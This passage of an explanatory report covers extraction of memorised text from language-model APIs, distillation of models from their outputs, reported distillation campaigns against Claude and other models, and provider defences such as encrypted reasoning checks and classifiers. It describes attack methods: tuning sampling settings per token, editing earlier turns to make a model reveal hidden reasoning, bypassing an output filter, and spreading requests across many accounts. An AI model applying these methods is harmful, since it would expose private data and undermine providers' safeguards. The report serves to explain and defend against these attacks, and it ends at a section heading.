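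Hayes and colleagues found that tests that use greedy decoding miss much of what repeated sampling can recover. They tested Pythia 2.8B, an open model, on 10,000 e-mails from the Enron collection, which was in its training data. Greedy decoding recovered 1.3% of the test passages, but up to 9.04% were recoverable with enough samples. With a larger Pythia model, one passage had a 16.2% chance of appearing in each sample, but greedy decoding never produced it because one of its 50 tokens was only the second most likely.

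Repeated sampling rarely produced e-mails that were not in the training data. For 4.4% of the training passages, the model had at least a 90% chance of producing the passage within 500,000 tries. The same was true of only 0.3% of unseen passages, so most of the matches reflected memorisation rather than luck.

### The best settings a caller could choose

The value of p depends on the sampling settings. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu and colleagues estimate the risk if a caller could choose the best settings for each token. They call an API (l, b)-inextractable if recovering any protected passage of l tokens takes at least 2ᵇ tries on average. At b = 0, one request is enough. At b = 10, it takes 1,024 tries, which corresponds to a p of about 0.001. The most exposed passage determines b for the whole collection.

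Privacy researchers often use a different standard, indistinguishability, which limits how much an observer can learn about whether a particular text was in the training data. Liu and colleagues prove that this doesn't guarantee protection from extraction. For example, a model may be likely to output a famous passage whether or not one particular copy was in its training data. Removing that copy would change little, and the API would still reproduce the passage.

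To find the best settings, they use each correct token's rank among the model's predictions. For a token of rank r, the caller can set k = r in top-k sampling, which keeps that token and removes all the less likely ones. A high temperature then makes the remaining r tokens almost equally likely, so the chance of drawing the correct one approaches 1/r. It can't be higher, because the correct token is the least likely of those that remain. Multiplying the 1/r values for every token in the passage gives an upper limit on p.

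The estimate also depends on m, the number of token probabilities the API shows. If the correct token is among the top m, the estimate uses 1/r. Otherwise it uses the model's ordinary probability. Suppose 49 tokens of a passage each rank first with probability 0.87, and one ranks second with probability 0.1.

| Visible probabilities (m) | Value for each top-ranked token | Value for the second-ranked token | Estimated chance for the passage |
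|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.1 | 1 in 9,200 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 or more | 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |

This estimate probably overstates how much hiding scores protects the text. A caller who can set the temperature to zero gets every top-ranked token without seeing any scores, because the sampling controls, not the scores, change how likely a token is to appear. The estimate also assumes a caller who knows the rank of each correct token and changes the settings to match, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge a real attacker could not do.

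If one setting applies to the whole reply, the chance of recovering the passage in the example is 1 in 9,200 at a temperature of 1 and zero under greedy decoding. If each correct token has only one competitor, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance to about 1 in 240, so the best setting varies from passage to passage. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B with about 900,000 overlapping web passages, sampling from the top 40 tokens never made more than about 1.5% of the passages extractable, even with 100,000 tries, because many passages contained a token outside the top 40.

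The team also tested defences on this model, using passages from books. Within about 4.3 billion tries (b = 32), 20% of the passages were extractable. Instruction training and further training against verbatim copying lowered the share to 0.4%, and adding restrictions on API access lowered it to 0.03%. These experiments used open models, not live APIs.

The fall to 0.4% may partly reflect text that the training hid but did not remove. The estimate assumes that the best prompt for recovering a passage is the text that originally preceded it. The team checked this assumption on GPT-2, which had no chat training. In the 2023 experiments, gpt-3.5-turbo rarely completed passages when given their openings, even though it had produced all of them in response to another prompt.

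An attacker who would accept any protected passage is much more likely to succeed than one who wants a particular passage. If a collection has a million passages and each has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of appearing in a reply, the chance that the reply contains at least one of them could be as high as 1 in 4,300.

### Which interface choices matter

The ability to continue text makes the largest measured difference, with a gap between 3.5% and 75% for the two GPT-3.5 models. Prefill can restore some of this ability in a chat API, but removing prefill gives little protection if the model continues a book when asked, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did.

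Sampling controls matter most for partly memorised passages, like the one in the example. If each of a passage's 50 tokens has a probability of 0.999 at a temperature of 1, the model produces the whole passage 95% of the time, so fixing the temperature at 1 barely helps. Top-k or top-p truncation can prevent the model from producing passages that contain an unlikely token, provided the caller can't turn it off.

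Hiding log-probabilities doesn't stop someone from recovering a known book. Ahmed and colleagues had none for any of their four models. Log-probabilities are more useful to someone looking for unknown private text, who has to separate memorised passages from invented ones. Nasr and colleagues did this by comparing the probability the model assigned to a text with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Neither team needed logit bias, which was central to recovering the last layer.

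Output filters can block copied text regardless of how the caller prompted the model. In early runs of the book experiments, Google's API sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, though the team found ways around this. A filter that looks for matches also needs a list of texts to protect. A provider can compile one for published novels, but often will not know which phone numbers or e-mail signatures in its training data are private.

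## Training a copy on a model's answers

Developers can copy a model's skills by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. A filter that blocks copied novels doesn't prevent this, because the useful answers are new text that the model writes on request. Distillation needs only that text, not log-probabilities, logit bias or prefill, so the API changes that stopped callers from recovering a model's last layer don't prevent it either. Anthropic's API offers neither log-probabilities nor logit bias, yet Anthropic has reported distillation campaigns of well over 100 million requests.

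### From prompts to a trained student

The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student. The developer first chooses prompts that cover the skills the student should learn. These prompts can come from public question sets, from the logs of the developer's own product, or from the teacher itself, which can write thousands of variations on a few examples.

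A program sends each prompt through the chat API and saves the reply. Developers often request several replies to each prompt, because sampling produces different solutions to the same problem. They then remove refusals, duplicates and unfinished answers. They can check maths results against known answers and run tests on code. Where no such check exists, another model can grade the reply.

The last step is to fine-tune the student. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the training loss is

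L(text) = −(1/n) Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where q is the student's probability for the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower this loss over all the examples.

If the developer also has the teacher's complete distribution p at each position, the loss can use every token v in the vocabulary:

L(full) = −(1/n) Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log q(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

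In the earlier example, the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 66.5%, "no" 24.5% and "maybe" 9.0%. Suppose the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The text loss is 0.69 if the teacher answers "yes", 1.20 if it answers "no" and 1.61 if it answers "maybe". The full loss is the average of those three numbers weighted by the teacher's probabilities, so it is 0.90 whatever the teacher answers. Its minimum is 0.83, reached when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

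If the teacher's answers are sampled at a temperature of 1, the two losses have the same average and the same ideal student. The full distribution gives the student more information per answer. One response with the full distribution shows that "no" had a 24.5% chance, while a student trained on text would need many replies to learn this. But full distributions are simple to use only when teacher and student have the same vocabulary, while any model can train on text. In the maths experiment by Nie and colleagues, training on text alone copied almost all of the teacher's gain, so the scores could add little.

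AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in his Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, traces the term "distillation" to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. Lambert thinks "synthetic data" would be a better name for what developers now do with text from an API.

### What students have learned from their teachers

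The first attacks of this kind copied much simpler models. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked services that let customers train a classifier and sell access to its predictions. For a logistic regression with two classes, the returned probability p satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b

where x is the caller's input and w and b are the secret weights. With d input values there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them. The team copied a model on Amazon's service that recognised handwritten digits with 650 queries, and the copy was equivalent to the original. Withholding the probabilities made such attacks take more queries but didn't prevent them.

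Nobody can solve for billions of weights this way, so a student model only approximates its teacher. Early results were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters rated about 70% of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and skill, the students hardly improved unless their training data covered the tasks being tested.

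On one of those tests, a set of factual questions, ChatGPT answered 31% correctly, and the 13-billion-parameter model answered 20% correctly before any imitation training. Training on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations lowered the model's score to 15%, while training on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling the test raised it to 27%. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style from the conversations, which made it harder for the raters to judge the content of their answers.

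Experiments in 2025 used reasoning traces, in which the teacher model works through a problem at length before answering. Three of these experiments used student models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family. AIME is a US mathematics competition for school students, with 30 questions a year.

| Experiment | Teacher | Examples | Student size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s1*, by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 32 billion parameters | AIME 2024: 26.7% before, 50.0% after |
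| *DeepSeek-R1*, by DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | About 800,000 | 32 billion parameters | AIME 2024: 72.6% after |
| *OpenThoughts*, by Guha, Marten and colleagues | Alibaba's QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | 7 billion parameters | AIME 2025: 53% after |

The increase in the first row is seven more correct answers out of 30, so its exact size is uncertain. The same student also improved from 49.0% to 56.6% on a test of graduate-level science questions. Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 problems from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3% on AIME, hardly better than training on the chosen 1,000, while training on 1,000 problems picked at random gave 36.7%.

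DeepSeek distilled its own model, so it didn't need anyone's permission. It also trained a model of the same size as the distilled one using only reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This worked less well than training on a stronger model's solutions. The model scored 47.0% on AIME, 25.6 points below the distilled model.

The OpenThoughts team compared many ways of building a training set. They found no significant benefit from filtering out wrong answers, but choosing better questions and collecting up to 16 answers to each improved the results. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, despite scoring lower on some tests, so a provider can't assume that only its most capable model is worth copying.

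The newer results don't quite contradict Gudibande and colleagues, who also found that students improve on tasks their training covers. Reasoning traces show the intermediate steps, whereas most of ChatGPT's 2023 answers gave little more than a conclusion. The newer students also started with more knowledge. Qwen2.5 had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, and the model in the first experiment could solve eight of the 30 AIME problems before it was trained on any of Gemini's solutions. A thousand traces probably taught it to apply that knowledge in longer, step-by-step reasoning. The traces would help a model without that knowledge much less, and gains in competition maths don't show how well the method copies other abilities, such as running a long software project.

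### The campaigns Anthropic reported

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven laboratories, including the original three.

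| Laboratory | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
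| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total | – |
| SenseTime | – | No total | – |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than 11 times the February total. They cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the laboratories. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, more than half of Alibaba's average of 1.6 million a day over three months. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

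Anthropic had already made a smaller claim about Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps the one in the September report, so the two totals can't be added. If both counts are right, at least 122 million exchanges occurred after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day until the end of July. Alternatively, the June count may have been incomplete, and Anthropic may have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it sent the letter.

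Not every exchange is used as a training example. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its model-training software. In the February report, Anthropic describes DeepSeek having Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which gives a reward signal for reinforcement learning. This is another way around the lack of token scores, since Claude gives its judgement of the student model's answer as ordinary text.

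Some of the prompts came from people who didn't know they were talking to Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, showed the customers Claude's replies as if they were Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It accuses DeepSeek of similar conduct. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' conversations through Claude without showing them the results. The messages contained names, e-mail addresses, company documents and working passwords, so the copying companies' users were also victims.

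A laboratory can obtain a model's answers without calling the API itself. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had got them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the customers' exchanges. Limiting each account's requests doesn't prevent this, because thousands of paying customers have already generated the text.

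Several of the campaigns tried to obtain Claude's protected reasoning as well as its answers, which the next section takes up.

### What OpenAI, Google and the US government reported

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a US law and policy journal. Later that year, OpenAI also stopped an attempt to extract protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Google's example was much smaller, at 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare, another law and policy publication.

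The White House took up the accusations in an April memo. In July its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, its newest model. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI jointly published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory about the copying of US models. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024 through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.

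The advisory names the models that each company allegedly copied, and some details are hard to accept as written. It says DeepSeek distilled 12 US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of the four Claude models on the list existed. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are among the 12, but they came out in August or September 2025, after the stated period. DeepSeek later updated V3 and R1, and the agencies may have meant those versions, but they don't say so. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released under a licence allowing almost any use.

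The NSA, CISA and FBI also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek's report on V3, where the figure was published, states that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, including those on data. It is therefore not the cost of the whole project, whether or not DeepSeek copied another company's model.

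### How far to trust the figures

All of the large totals come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check them because it has published neither the requests nor the account records. Anthropic based its February attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and other companies confirmed some of the attributions. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. These links would be strong evidence if others could examine them.

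Shared infrastructure makes it hard to count each laboratory's exchanges with Claude. Proxy services resell access to many customers and mix their traffic, and Anthropic found that some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic could be right that all three used Claude and still attribute millions of exchanges to the wrong one. The totals are better evidence of the scale of the traffic than of each laboratory's share.

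Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It competes with the accused firms and supports limits on chip exports to China, and in February it argued that distillation strengthens the case for those limits. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, a Bloomberg story, adds that Anthropic was preparing to go public and that cheaper copies could undercut its prices. These interests don't make the figures false. The accusations from OpenAI and the US agencies support the general picture, though the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own data.

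A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents provides better independent evidence that the practice is common. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, the documents describe researchers and companies using output from US models to build training data for Qwen and other systems. They don't confirm Anthropic's totals or its claims about fraudulent accounts.

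The accused firms have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond at the time to Bloomberg, NDTV Profit's source. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment about the June letter when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered it in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. According to VOA, Moonshot has told Chinese media that Kimi K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. When reviewers for *Nature* examined DeepSeek's paper on R1 in 2025, the company said that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained text those models had written.

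Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the US advisory groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. The newspaper also complained that the advisory gave no evidence for its accusations. That is a fair criticism of the lists of models, which come without samples or explanations. The ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't address the specific charges of stolen payment cards, false identities and diverted customer messages.

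### How much the copied answers explain

Even if the totals are right, they don't show how much the copied answers improved anyone's model. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it published no scores. The 2025 experiments make the claim plausible, and they also show that volume is a poor guide to improvement, since a thousand well-chosen examples did nearly as well as 59,000. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February could have been trivial or useful, depending on what they contained.

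According to a reader's comment on Interconnects, Lambert concluded that the effect on Chinese laboratories was real but mixed, and negligible for DeepSeek, and he thinks restricting chips would matter more than policing API outputs. Lambert was responding to the February figures, before Anthropic raised its count for DeepSeek about eightyfold.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told VOA that another model's answers are most useful in post-training, which refines how a model performs particular tasks. Pretraining, the earlier stage, gives the model its basic abilities and takes enormous computing power. Chan therefore expects measures against distillation to slow the updates some Chinese laboratories release between their flagship models, and limits on computing power to do more damage to the flagships. This fits the experiments, in which every student model had already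 been pretrained.

The main test case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot presented on 16 July 2026, roughly five weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts doubted whether Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities in so short a time. Five weeks is far too short to pretrain a model of K3's size on Fable's answers, but long enough to add some of them during post-training. Anthropic's account gives little support to the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers. Anthropic says that most of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded went to its Opus models, and the only attempt to copy Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. The US government may have had other information.

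K3 has also sometimes called itself Claude. *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a report by the Russian news site The Insider, cites an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who found that K3 did so in a significant share of answers. Training on Claude's output would explain this, but so would training on web pages that quote Claude, or on the output of another model that had learned from Claude. Anthropic's later accusation raises another possibility. If Moonshot was forwarding some requests to Claude, some of those answers may have been Claude's. Researchers could rule this out by running K3's published weights on their own machines.

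*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw no evidence for the distillation claims and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. But innovation and copying can both contribute to the same model. Separating their effects would require training K3's base model with and without the disputed answers and comparing the results, which only Moonshot has the data to do.

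Kevin Xu, who writes the technology blog Interconnected, argued that independent laboratories turn to distillation because they lack the user data that a large technology company can draw from its other businesses. He wrote this before Anthropic accused Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, of the biggest distillation campaign of all. Alibaba may need the answers less than Moonshot does, as Xu allowed for such companies, but if the accusation is true, it still found Claude's answers useful despite having plenty of its own data.

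Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that strong open-weight models now let developers distil without using Claude or GPT. This makes a student model's good results or familiar phrasing weaker evidence of which teacher it had.

### The charge of double standards

China's Ministry of Commerce said in July that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026). At least one case is documented. The US company Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the first stage of fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 as an open model, so Thinking Machines had permission that Moonshot lacked for Claude.

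A stronger version of the complaint concerns the enormous quantities of books, articles and code that providers used to train their models without asking the authors. The providers then wrote terms forbidding customers to train competitors on the models' outputs. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Three months before Anthropic also accused SenseTime, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the company, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it.

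Providers can argue that training a model on a library is different from using false accounts to copy a competitor's product. An author whose novel was used for training without payment may find that distinction less clear. The terms also apply to everyone, including university researchers and US start-ups that pay for every request under their own names. Their case is harder to dismiss than that of an operator with a stolen credit card, because they paid for the answers and only used them in a way the provider objects to.

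## Hidden reasoning and the checks that protect it

Callers rarely see a model's full reasoning trace, so some of the campaigns against Claude and GPT made special efforts to obtain it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls such traces a prime target and notes that companies usually hide them from users. Hiding them is awkward because the model needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues, and with a stateless API the caller has to send that reasoning back.

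### What a trace adds to an answer

Suppose a teacher model solves a maths problem with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token answer. A student trained on both has 2,050 tokens to learn from instead of 50. The trace may include a method that failed, the check that exposed the failure, and the second method that worked. The answer normally has only the second method, tidied up, or just the result. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Combatting adversarial distillation* says traces are so valuable because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

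A student model that sees only results has to find the steps itself. If a solution takes ten steps and the student gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets the whole solution right about 35% of the time, and a wrong result doesn't show which step failed. A trace gives the student an example of every step and can also teach it to check its work. If the student learns to catch and fix half of its errors, it gets each step right 95% of the time and solves about 60% of such problems.

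A reasoning trace may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. *RECAST* (2026), a paper on reconstructing reasoning when only the answer is visible, cites earlier research in which models' written reasoning left out factors that had influenced their answers. Such omissions are a problem for an auditor who wants to know why a model gave an answer, but a developer training a copy can still use the trace if it improves the student model.

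Providers also give a safety reason for hiding traces. OpenAI argues that a student model trained on harmless coding and defensive security work may gain skills useful for attacks, without the original model's safeguards. Anthropic's example is GLM-5.3, an open-weights model from Zhipu. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic says Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading US models to develop it. A US standards centre rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weights model for cyber work to date. Anyone can run an open-weights model on their own machines, where no provider can refuse a request or close an account.

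### Summaries, encrypted blocks or nothing

The simplest way to protect a trace is to return none of it, as OpenAI's Chat Completions does. This causes a problem when the model uses tools. Suppose a model debugging a program has ruled out two of three possible causes and requested a file to test the third. If the next API request includes the file but not the earlier reasoning, the model has a record of what it requested but not why, and may start again from the beginning.

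A summary gives the caller a shorter, readable account of the reasoning. It helps an end user follow a long task and can help a developer notice that the model has misunderstood the question. It is a poor replacement for the trace when the model resumes work, because it may omit details the model needs.

The provider encrypts the whole reasoning trace so that only its own servers can read it, then returns it to the caller. The caller sends it back with the next request, and the server decrypts it and gives it to the model. The provider then doesn't have to store the reasoning itself, as Tom's Hardware explains in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. This suits customers who don't want a provider to keep their data.

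The three large providers package the encrypted reasoning differently:

- Anthropic returns thinking blocks before the visible text. Each has a field for readable text, which may be empty or hold a summary, and a signature field. Anthropic describes the signature as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, so an empty-looking block can still carry thousands of tokens.
- OpenAI's Responses API returns reasoning items. A developer can request the encrypted content and send it back, or leave the item on OpenAI's server.
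- Google attaches thought signatures to parts of a Gemini reply, such as a tool call. The developer returns each signature with the part it came with, and can request a readable summary separately.

In all these designs, the caller holds the encrypted block and controls the conversation around it, so an altered conversation could lead the model to disclose its reasoning. Independent researchers demonstrated this on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's APIs in early July 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers could no longer repeat the attacks after the providers had acknowledged the findings.

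The extraction campaign that OpenAI linked partly to Moonshot was under way at the same time. It began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. That is about four requests per user, far too few to trigger an ordinary per-account limit. OpenAI ended the campaign by 28 July and said that the requests had not necessarily succeeded and that nobody had broken the encryption or got into a database. However, one of its fixes closed a route by which someone holding another user's encrypted reasoning could recover the contents. The reasoning can repeat private details from a conversation, so the weakness threatened customers as well as OpenAI.

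### How preserved thinking works

According to Anthropic's developer help page *Preserved thinking*, editing the conversation before a thinking block could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning, and distillation campaigns commonly altered earlier turns for this purpose. Anthropic responded with checks that it calls preserved thinking, starting with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. They allow Claude to reuse a thinking block only in the conversation that produced it.

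The process has five steps:

1. Claude produces a reply, and the API returns its thinking block with a signature.
2. The caller adds a new message and sends back the block with the system message, the tool definitions and the earlier messages.
3. The API uses the signature to check that everything before the block is unchanged.
4. It checks that the model now handling the request may read the block.
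5. On some models, it also checks that the block belongs to this account or a linked one.

A server that keeps no record of the conversation can still carry out the third step, commonly by using a hash, a short fingerprint of a text that changes if even one character does. The server computes a hash of the conversation, seals it with a secret key, and gives it to the caller. When the caller sends both back, the server computes the hash again and compares the two. Without the key, the caller can't make a valid sealed hash for a different text. Anthropic's signature presumably works in a similar way.

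The API excludes thinking blocks from the text it compares, but each thinking block records the one before it. A caller can therefore shorten a long conversation by removing thinking blocks from the start of the history. Removing one from the middle makes every later block invalid, according to Anthropic's developer documentation.

The fourth step keeps a new model's reasoning away from older models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Fable 5.1 can read reasoning blocks from Claude Opus 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and earlier models, but none of them can read its blocks. A developer can move a conversation to Fable 5.1 and keep the earlier reasoning, but moving it back loses the reasoning Fable 5.1 produced. Anthropic says it is concerned that less capable models have weaker safeguards, so a trace would be less secure if they could read it.

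The account check, added later, treats accounts in the same organisation as linked, so colleagues can continue each other's conversations. It stops an outsider who obtains a leaked transcript from using Claude to read the reasoning inside it. It also makes saved transcripts less useful to a distillation campaign, because a banned operator can no longer open a new account and continue with the old reasoning blocks.

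The API's response to a failed check depends on which check failed. If the model or account isn't allowed to read a block, the API removes the block and continues. If the conversation has changed, the API rejects the request by default and returns an error that identifies the first invalid block. Developers can instead have the API drop that block and all later ones, in which case the request succeeds and the response lists what was removed. Returning an error exposes a programming mistake early. Dropping blocks keeps a product running, but the model loses its earlier reasoning and may use many tokens working it out again.

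### A valid and an invalid second turn

A developer runs a coding assistant with the system message "You are a coding agent." and one tool, which reads files. An end user asks it to fix a failing test. Claude's reply contains a thinking block and a visible question about which file the test is in.

In the valid case, the developer's program sends back the same system message, tool definition and user message, followed by Claude's unchanged reply. It then adds the end user's new message, which names the file. Nothing before the thinking block has changed, so Claude can use its earlier reasoning. The program can also raise the output token limit, because the check doesn't cover that setting.

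The invalid case differs by one character. The program puts the current time in the system message, which contains 14:02 in the first request and 14:03 in the second. Because the changed message comes before the thinking block, the API rejects the second request, and sending it again produces the same error. If the developer has chosen to drop blocks instead, Claude sees the visible conversation, including its own question about the file, but none of the reasoning behind it. The developer can avoid the problem by leaving the original system message unchanged and adding the new time in a later system message.

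In a longer conversation, the model loses more reasoning when the edit is closer to the start. For example, the tenth request carries nine earlier replies. If each has a thinking block and the program changes the third user message, only the first two blocks remain valid.

This check protects the reasoning but doesn't verify that the conversation history is real. Callers can still invent turns before the first thinking block, and the signature will then match the invented history. They can also add any message at the end, because normal conversations grow that way. The signature therefore can't stop a caller from asking for the reasoning in an unaltered conversation, and Anthropic relies on other safeguards to handle such requests.

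### Which models and accounts the checks cover

Anthropic began with new accounts, where it says it sees the most distillation-related abuse. The cut-off is midnight UTC at the start of 31 August 2026. The help page gives the following coverage:

| Claude model | Conversation check, accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Conversation check, older accounts | Account check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | No |
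| Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The same dates apply to customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so changing hosts doesn't avoid the conversation check. When only Fable 5.1 had the check, Anthropic told developers that later models would enforce it for everyone. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 still exempted older accounts, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the first to enforce it for all accounts. The delay gave existing customers more time to change their software, but it also let any distillers with older accounts avoid the check on four models.

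### Classifiers and the October results

Anthropic also uses classifiers, which are models trained to recognise particular kinds of request. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes two that screen for direct and indirect attempts to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. Internal and outside teams tried to bypass them, and Anthropic then fixed the gaps they found.

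Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage system for stopping a model from giving dangerous help. The first stage uses little compute and screens every exchange based on the model's internal activations. It passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that examines both the request and the reply. Because most traffic never reaches the second stage, the whole system adds only about 1% to the compute required. The classifiers for reasoning extraction may share this design.

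Anthropic claims that fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests trigger the reasoning classifiers. At a rate just below that limit, the classifiers would block almost 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. The share of blocked requests that are legitimate depends on how common extraction attempts are. If one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifiers catch them all, up to half of the blocked requests could be legitimate.

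Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters story, quotes the underlying measure, which is a 10- to 100-fold drop in the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract. This is equivalent to a 90% to 99% reduction.

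The measure excludes the ordinary answers that distillers collect, so it doesn't mean that distillation as a whole fell by 90%. It also doesn't isolate the effect of preserved thinking, because in the same period Anthropic introduced the classifiers and took stronger action against abusive accounts, including bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests.

These are Anthropic's own measurements, and KultureGeek points out that no independent audit has confirmed them. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so if distillers found a method it doesn't recognise, the count could fall while the real amount stayed the same. Distillers could also have moved to another provider. Anthropic's tests cover only the attacks that it and its testers have thought of. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, Anthropic says it doesn't know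 how long the defences will withstand new distillation techniques.

A hundredfold reduction can also leave enough traces to be useful. A campaign that used to collect a million would still get 10,000. In the experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, 1,000 were enough for a large improvement in competition maths. The reduction would hinder a laboratory more if it wanted traces from many fields or had to discard most of what it collected.

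### OpenAI's checks on GPT-6.2

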